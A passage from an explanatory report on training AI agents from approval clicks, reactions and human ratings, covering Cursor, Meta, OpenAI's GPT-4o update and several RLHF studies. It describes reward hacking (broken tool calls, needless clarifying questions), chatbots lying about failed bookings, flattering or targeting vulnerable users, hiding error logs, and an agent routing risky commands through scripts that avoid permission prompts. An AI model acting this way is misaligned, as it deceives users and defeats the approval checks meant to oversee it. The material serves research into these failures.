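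Hedwig's test setup also treated a simulated user's approval of at least 90 percent of past actions as evidence that the user preferred fewer check-ins and that Hedwig could skip the approval step for low-risk plans. Claude Code's users, who approve 97 percent of prompts, would typically meet that threshold. If each decision independently had a 97 percent chance of being an approval, a user would meet it after 20 decisions about 98 percent of the time.

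A person who approves by reflex would pass even more easily, and the setup would classify them as wanting less supervision. They might, since people who click without reading often find prompts annoying, but their clicks would not be evidence that the agent had earned more freedom. A careful reviewer would also pass if nearly everything the agent proposed was acceptable, even if they valued the chance to catch the rare exception.

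Hedwig does not rely on the approval rate alone. Users can set hard constraints, such as a ban on editing a production folder, which the software checks before the learned score. If Hedwig infers that a user prefers fewer check-ins, it skips the approval step only for low-risk plans that don't touch security-sensitive files. Users can also inspect what Hedwig has inferred and revoke trust in one area, such as changes to the project's public interface, without erasing the rest. Refusals, corrections and failed tests can all lead to more supervision.

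This answers much of the objection when the user is attentive, but less of it when they approve by reflex. Such a user rarely refuses or corrects anything, so the program has little evidence to weigh against the approvals, and once an action stops triggering prompts, the program gets no new answers about it. Failed tests still provide independent evidence, but only of mistakes that tests can detect. How carefully the user reviewed each change could be the most useful signal here, but Shukla and colleagues did not test whether it helps Hedwig recognise careless approval.

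They also tested Hedwig with two personas instead of real users, writing 20 synthetic decisions for each and replaying them three times to train the program. The cautious persona refused changes to interfaces, data models and configuration, while the permissive one approved 19 of its 20 actions. Hedwig then carried out two small programming tasks involving 11 edits. A separate language model judged that the cautious persona would want to review four of those edits and the permissive persona none.

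Hedwig checked in six times for the cautious persona, catching all four edits and asking about two more. Claude Code, with the same persona's preferences written in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. For the permissive persona, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so they describe the results as illustrative.

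In a related exercise with 15 decisions per persona, going by the paper's own explanation of its figures, the cautious persona's history moved the weight on risky types of change towards automatic approval, while the permissive persona's history moved it towards more checking. This is puzzling because their habits would suggest the reverse. The weights work together, so no single weight determines the outcome, but the result is a reason to examine what the program learned as well as how often it asked for approval.

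Both of the main test personas consistently followed clear preferences, and neither approved actions because it was tired or had stopped reading. Someone who approved for those reasons could easily have produced the same 19 approvals out of 20 as the permissive developer.

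## How products train models on accept buttons and reactions

Hedwig's online learning adjusts a small program that serves one user. Some companies have instead used clicks to update the language model itself, which changes its behavior for everyone. Their published accounts cover training on code suggestions that programmers accepted, edits they kept, and hearts or thumbs-up that users gave to a chatbot's answers. None describes training on answers to permission prompts, but they show what models can learn when users' clicks become a reward.

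### Suggestions accepted with the Tab key

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, in which a model predicts the programmer's next change. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor suggests the change. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing, and Cursor trains the model on these choices.

Such clicks are attractive because they are plentiful. According to Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, training a reward model typically takes at least tens of thousands of human comparisons. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

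Cursor wanted to show fewer suggestions that people would reject, because unwanted suggestions are distracting. One way is to filter out suggestions people seem unlikely to accept. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot had such a filter, which scored each suggestion by logistic regression on 11 features and hid any that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead changed the model that writes the suggestions, using a policy gradient method. The model varies its behaviour at random, and training makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely.

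In a simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. For any threshold t, rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection give an expected reward of p − t. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

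The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and people accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, people therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main change was fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. These figures don't measure the quality of the accepted code.

Acceptance also depends on more than the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers' habits, the project and the state of the editor help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. If some people accept almost anything, a model trained like Tab can get more reward by showing them more suggestions, including poor ones.

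GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but according to its article *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, such as the end of a variable name, that are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub therefore also began to count how many suggested characters programmers accepted and did not later delete. An early version trained by reinforcement learning padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

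For another Copilot feature, next edit suggestions, GitHub used clicks to test models but not to train them. A large reasoning model graded the suggestions during training, and GitHub then compared the most promising versions in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to versions. In its November 2025 release, GitHub showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions and raised the acceptance rate by 26.5 percent, very close to Cursor's result. A newer Copilot model, described in Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026), learned partly from an older model's completions that a language model had filtered for quality.

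Clicks still influence a model that a company selects through A/B tests. But GitHub was choosing among a few dozen finished models, which leaves much less room to exploit a flaw in the measure than training a model with thousands of small updates that each push it towards more clicks.

### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company can release an improved version about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version.

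Coding models usually train in simulated projects, where software can run the agent's commands and check the results. Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that training on real sessions avoids the problem. They release new versions quickly so that the feedback is about the model they are training, since feedback on an older version may concern behaviour that the current one has dropped.

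In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. The improvements are modest, but the first two measures are stricter than counting clicks on an accept button, because a programmer who accepts an edit may delete it ten minutes later.

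Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. One was to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Under the rewards in the Tab example, attempting a task with a 10 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, which is worse than the zero from a discarded example. Composer did not need to plan this, since training made the penalised attempts less likely, which would have left broken calls relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as failures.

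The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made further questions worse than editing. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less often, and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

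An agent trained on approvals could learn to avoid penalties in a similar way. If training penalised refused actions but not actions that needed no approval, it could favour commands that avoid the prompt. For example, an agent might put a risky operation inside a Python script that a standing rule already allows. A designer who left such actions out of the training data would repeat the mistake Cursor made with broken calls.

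### Whether real users expose bad behaviour

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training on live products, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores feedback. But they think it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving". Each attempt at reward hacking works like a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

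The first half of this argument has some support. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes that difference between training and use.

The clarifying questions are weaker support for the second half. Users' responses did not correct that behaviour, and the reward kept encouraging it until Cursor's engineers saw the editing rate fall and intervened. The company's monitoring served as the bug report. Jackson and colleagues make their argument conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and the two hacks happened because the reward failed to do that.

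Users can also penalise only what they notice. Suppose Composer writes code that passes its tests but saves customers' passwords in a log file. The programmer sees the feature working, keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so it counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but it may be months before anyone finds the passwords. Training can even favour such a hidden error if avoiding it would make the agent slower or its code more cumbersome. A later section covers experiments on human raters that directly test whether training can make errors harder for people to notice.

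Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that quickly annoy users, such as a broken feature, a slow response or a pointless question. It is much less convincing for dangerous commands, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted ones even though the danger was visible on screen.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer without interruption and feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But judging the complete result makes it harder to credit or blame any one action. Cursor found with a later model, Composer 2.5, that one failed tool call among hundreds had very little effect on the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint. This method requires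 identifying the mistake first, and a user pleased with the finished work may never look for the dangerous command that helped produce it.

### Hearts on a chatbot's answers

Chatbots also collect feedback when users react to an answer with a heart or a thumbs-up. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used hearts to train a version of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. To give a heart, users had to hold a finger on the message and choose the "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received one.

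The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. To give the model enough positive examples, they raised the share of messages with hearts in the data from 0.1 to 10 percent. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

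| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 percent increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The version that received the extra hearts also had the largest drop in helpfulness, as scored by a separate model trained on expert judgements. It became more cheerful, and people responded most in role play, relationship support and casual conversation.

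The farewells show how a model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate data. People often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The farewell and the heart usually both happened because the user was satisfied, but training rewarded the chatbot for the farewell. It then said goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly and before the user had finished. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

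The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that declines to help. Filtering out the examples responsible barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, although people did give hearts to answers they thought were correct.

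The reward model predicted hearts well, so prediction error doesn't explain these results. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how many hearts people gave. But the hearts mostly reflected tone and mood.

### Why Meta limited the use of reactions

Meta took a more cautious approach with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The team also built models to predict users' behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, but concluded that these were unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. It listed four biases. Approval prompts could plausibly produce a version of each, shown in the last column, but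 nobody has tested these counterparts.

| Bias | What happened in chat | Possible counterpart for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skipped early clarifying questions and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, which favoured long answers over questions | Users approve early commands without judging them and object only to the finished work |
| Ending bias | Users gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, which rewarded flattery | Users approve more late in a session, which rewards whatever the agent proposes then |
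| Different rates by activity | Romantic role play and image requests had different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a model could score the activity instead of the answer | Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of permission requests, so a model could score the type of dialog |
| Earlier context | The models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages | Users who liked the agent's last change approve its next command without reading it |

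For example, if an agent tends to delete temporary files at the end of a session, when users are least attentive, a reward model could learn to score deletion especially highly.

Meta had a separate problem with the twelfth version of its model. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. But a reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time, and in the A/B test, the average engagement of active users fell by 2.9 percent. The first reward model's scores had become unreliable for the new version's answers. Both reward models were trained on annotators' comparisons, so careful labelling did not prevent the problem. The team now aims to keep the predicted win rate below 65 percent, and it uses the thumbs-up and continuation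 models only to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of reactions contributing to a bad update involved ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then one of the chatbot's main models. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

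OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not measure how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data probably played a part but has not been shown to be the only cause.

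OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released it. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used in training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their reactions will do well in a test that counts those reactions, so the test provides little independent evidence.

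The same would be true of a coding agent trained to win approvals and then tested by its approval rate. Cursor's tests of Composer only partly guard against this, because they measure whether edits persist and whether users complain, which is also close to what the company rewards.

A simulation by a mental-health company shows how one reward can make several results look better at once. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested different rewards for a support chatbot called Ash, with a second model playing the user. When they rewarded only users' agreement with the chatbot, agreement rose by 8.6 percentage points, users seemed more likely to come back, and signs of distress fell. But users also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were revealing less rather than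 feeling better.

Another reward combined 26 predictions about users' behaviour, some of them about the same behaviour over different periods. It slightly outperformed agreement alone on predicted return visits, but signs of distress did not fall significantly. The company then trained a chatbot on the combined reward and tested it with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share who returned a week later rose by 2.6 percentage points. The company compared the rewards with each other only on simulated users, because it considered the riskier versions unsafe to test on vulnerable people.

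### How an approval differs from a reaction

Reactions are optional and don't affect the user's task. Most people don't react, and it is hard to tell what that means. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, including many that users probably liked. An approval prompt avoids this problem because the agent waits until the person answers, so developers get an answer from everyone who sees the prompt, not just the few who feel strongly enough to react.

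Permission prompts give people a reason to approve a command regardless of what it does, because refusing can hold up the whole task. People don't need to send a heart to receive the next message, and programmers can ignore a code suggestion and keep typing. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo where developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Part of this gap must exist because a code suggestion is a guess about what someone wants to write, while a command is usually a sensible step in a task. But accepting a suggestion shows more of a preference when the person can easily turn suggestions down and routinely does.

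Applying Tab's reward to approval prompts would therefore give a very different result. The table uses the approval rates from Anthropic's experiment and the earlier assumption that people approve 98 percent of acceptable commands. The last column shows a much stricter reward of 0.05 for an approval and −0.95 for a refusal, which sets the threshold at 95 percent.

| Proposed command | Approval rate | Expected reward, 25% threshold | Expected reward, 95% threshold |
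|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 98% | +0.73 | +0.03 |
| Dangerous, all testers | 86.4% | +0.61 | −0.09 |
| Dangerous, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | +0.70 | about 0 |

With Tab's threshold, dangerous commands would receive nearly as much reward as acceptable ones. The stricter threshold separates them on average, but not late in a session, and it leaves little room for error. If a more reassuring description raised a dangerous command's approval rate from 86 to 96 percent, the command would receive a small reward instead of a penalty. The stricter threshold would also discourage useful commands that are slow or badly timed if people refused them slightly more often than it allows.

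Users also approve an action before it happens, whereas they give a heart after seeing the answer, so an approval can't reflect how the action turned out. For code, Cursor's measure of whether edits persist would add some of that missing information. It would work less well for a sent email or a deleted database, because users may be unable to undo those actions even if they regret them.

Charm probably matters less in approvals than in chat, because a shell command such as `npm test` has no tone to win the user over. Training could still change how the agent describes the command.

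Justified refusals, which scored low in Han and colleagues' work, would also go unrewarded if training relied on approval prompts. If an agent decides by itself not to run a dangerous command, no prompt appears, so nobody can approve the decision. Under Tab's reward, not proposing the command would earn 0, while proposing it would earn 0.61 on average.

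## What human raters reward and what models learn from it

Companies that train chatbots pay people to rate answers. A paid rater has instructions, time to read, and no work of their own that a rejection would delay. A programmer answering approval prompts usually has none of these advantages, though they know their own project better than a rater knows a stranger's question. Paid ratings therefore show roughly how well human approval works as a training signal under good conditions.

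### How often raters agree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to compare two answers from a small language model and either pick the better one or call them equal. For 500 pairs, they compared the majority verdict of three people with the verdict of a fourth. A match scored one point, and a pair that only one side called equal scored half a point. Agreement came to 62.7 percent. This is not far above chance, since people called about 31 percent of pairs equal, and two people answering at random at that rate would score about 55 percent. Because the same model wrote both answers, many of the choices were probably close.

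Agreement between raters is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with Python experience judge whether AI-written programs were correct. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the students had made independent mistakes, their verdicts would have had a correlation of only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49) with each other, so they were evidently making many of the same mistakes.

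### Agreement, confidence and length

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. The main evidence in 2023 came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, defines sycophancy as seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing their mistakes. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Its predictions were right for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

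Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The assistants of that time were far more sycophantic than one would expect from these figures. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

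*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreeing with users who are right from agreeing with users who are wrong, which the 2023 analysis did not do. A language model labelled each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scored how strongly each answer endorsed it. On a test set of 299 examples, the model's judgement of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92 percent of the time. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

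| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, voting on answers to their own questions | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a dataset about differing values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

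The first row is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. Its raters strongly preferred agreement when the user had made a valid factual claim (+14.5) but only weakly when the user had made an invalid moral one, which is much less worrying than a general preference for flattery. Chatbot Arena voters, however, often favoured answers that endorsed their own mistaken moral claims. Of the three groups, they are the most like people answering approval prompts, because they were judging responses to their own requests. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the voters' role may not explain the whole difference.

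Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when most users' claims are valid, a dataset can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a general association between agreement and reward. A log of approvals for mostly safe commands carries a similar risk, since a model may learn to favour whatever surface features those commands share.

Sycophancy has sources besides human ratings. In the same research, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

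The evidence on confidence and length is thinner. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. They also describe a model trained on upvotes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, which learned to write longer answers of lower quality. But Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected. Their model could write no more than 128 tokens, perhaps 100 words, which left little room for padding.

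### How the question changes the answer

Bansal and colleagues collected judgements of the same answers in two formats. People rated each answer separately from 1 to 7 in one format and compared two answers directly in the other. If someone rates one answer 5 and another 4, they should prefer the first in a direct comparison. The researchers checked how often the two formats gave the same result.

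| Result of the two formats | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as inconsistency in about 60 percent of comparisons. Most of that comes from ties, which are unsurprising on a seven-point scale. More troubling, when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Ordinary disagreement between raters must explain some of these reversals, but GPT-3.5-Turbo judged a larger set of pairs in both formats and reversed itself slightly more often.

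The format also affected how two trained systems compared. The researchers built one reward model from ratings and another from comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-based system gained 11.2 points over the untrained model and the ratings-based system gained 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, each system gained 4 to 5 points.

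An approval prompt resembles the rating format but has only two options. When people rated answers one at a time, they scored about 80 percent of them above the midpoint. Someone who would give one command a 5 and another a 7 would probably approve both, so the record would not show the difference.

People's choices also depend on what the screen displays. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants learned a simple delivery game in which they lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then chose between pairs of short clips of play. There are at least two sensible measures for comparing clips. One is the number of points scored during the clip. The other is regret, which is how far each move fell short of the best available move. A vehicle that picks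 up coins while driving away from its destination may do well on points and badly on regret. An RLHF algorithm relies on an assumption about which measure people use, and it learns the wrong goal if they use another.

The researchers tried to get people to choose between clips using the measure that an algorithm assumes they use. Displaying each clip's points or its regret shifted choices towards that measure, even though nobody told participants to use the number. The effect was clear, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked within the same game. In a new game, only the training in points, the simpler measure, carried over, and people who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating.

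Changing only the wording had a smaller effect. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards points. Asking which reflected better decision-making produced no reliable shift. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a third wording significantly moved people towards a measure it was not meant to encourage. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so the results are weak evidence about any particular phrase, but they suggest that a designer cannot predict a question's effect without testing it.

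Approval prompts are very open to this kind of ambiguity. One programmer may approve a command because it seems safe, another may approve the same command because it seems a sensible next step, and a third may approve it to let the work continue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A 2026 paper cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treats collecting preferences as survey design, which implies that developers should test approval prompts the way pollsters test questionnaires.

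### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

These weaknesses matter more once a model learns from the raters' judgements. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model's errors harder for people to notice, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

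Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. During training, an automatic stand-in for human judgement provided the reward. The researchers had noticed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests for a program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
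|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of human judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs became barely more correct, if at all. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending more time on them and writing more tests.

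The evaluators' comments help explain how the errors got past them. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence included convincing statistics. Faulty programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF they often passed all of the evaluator's tests. They were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up on reading the code and relied on those tests.

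Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. For the reading task, the software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information for the model being trained to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

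They then repeated one of the two reading setups with a newer model, complete passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, the reward hacking was still absent, but accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment. The code for that experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

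Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies cut long texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long document. The first argument is a weak defence of their paper's claim about standard practice, since a developer would normally try to avoid training on questions the model cannot answer. The second has more force for approval prompts, because someone who approves `python3 setup.py` from its description, without seeing the file, is in much the same position as a reward model that reads the argument but not the passage.

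The measurements of the evaluators are still valid despite the critique, because real people did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models. But the critique undermines the inference that ordinary, well-run RLHF produces such models. Most of the remaining support for that inference comes from the programming task, which is also the closest to a coding agent's work.

### Simulated users and hidden booking failures

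Unlike paid raters, users have a personal stake in the answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, but without real users. One language model played the chatbot, and another usually played the user and gave the feedback. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the conversations that had received especially good or bad feedback.

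In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight. The booking tool always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error. Simulated users tended to react badly when it told them about the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it carried on as if it had never tried, or raised doubts about whether the user should travel. Even users who aren't gullible would reward the false claim, because they can't see the error and they give feedback before they get to the airport and discover they have no booking.

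In a second scenario, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. The researchers made only some users reward encouragement and varied the proportion who did. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The problem would hardly show up in an average over all users, and the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

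Two attempts to prevent this behaviour had limited success.

| Mitigation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixing in data from safety training, up to 75 percent of the total | Reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved scores on safety tests |
| Having another model remove harmful conversations before training | Often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of the booking |

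The filter failed in the booking scenario because it removed only the conversations it could recognise as harmful, and the model was still rewarded for the subtler ones. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a dependable safeguard either, because after training that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would reward a lie or a dangerous suggestion. They do show that if users reward such behavior, a model can learn it quickly in training, even when it starts out well behaved. The GPT-4o update shows that real users' clicks can also push a model in a bad direction, although that case was much milder.

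Targeting is less of a risk with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A coding agent often has a good deal of information about its user from instruction files and the conversation so far. In principle, training on approvals could therefore produce an agent that behaves carefully with attentive users and less carefully with those who approve everything.

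### Reviewers who see only part of the work

The booking failures are an example of a more general problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses RLHF in the case where the agent sees everything and the person sees only part of it. The person judges the work based on what they believe probably happened.

In the main example, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to a command. If the installation then fails, the log shows no error, and the person cannot tell whether the agent hid an error or never attempted the installation.

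Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose that not attempting the installation is worth 0 to the person, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to repair it. A person who sees a silent log and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure will value it at −3. They will prefer that to the visible error at −5, even though a hidden failure is worse. They would have to be more than 83 percent sure of a hidden failure before they preferred the visible error.

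The general result follows from a short piece of algebra. For any way the agent might behave, let V be the average true value of its work, O the average amount by which people overestimate it, and U the average amount by which they underestimate it. The value that the work appears to have is then

apparent value = V + O − U

Training on people's judgements favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value. If a different behaviour has the highest true value (V), then O − U must be larger for the favoured behaviour, meaning that people overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the truly best one.

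Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, and discarding error messages is an example. They call the second overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. An agent might print a long log of a successful installation, which the person would rather not read, because they would suspect it had done nothing if it printed no output. A coding agent that surrounds every harmless command with paragraphs of reassurance would be doing something similar.

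The proof assumes that the person always sees the same thing when the same events occur, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that people choose by the standard formula applied to their beliefs. Real reviewers are less consistent, which is unlikely to reduce the errors. The theorem gives no estimate of how large the errors will be.

If the learning algorithm knows what the person could see and what they believed, it can correct for some of this. In four small simulated cases, an algorithm with that knowledge found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth, even with that knowledge, the feedback did not contain enough information to identify what the person wanted. Outside a simulation, the developer would also have to find out what people believe when they see a silent log.

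### Five rounds of training on approvals

A small difference in approval can become a large difference in behaviour when training repeats. Suppose an agent sometimes fails at a task and then either reports the failure honestly or conceals it. People approve an honest failure report 60 percent of the time and a concealed failure 95 percent of the time. At first, the agent conceals 10 percent of its failures. The developer keeps only the approved examples and trains the next version to produce each kind of report as often as it appears among them. If c is the current share of concealed failures, the next share is

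0.95c / (0.95c + 0.60(1 − c))

| Rounds of training | Failures concealed | Failures that people approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 74.4% |
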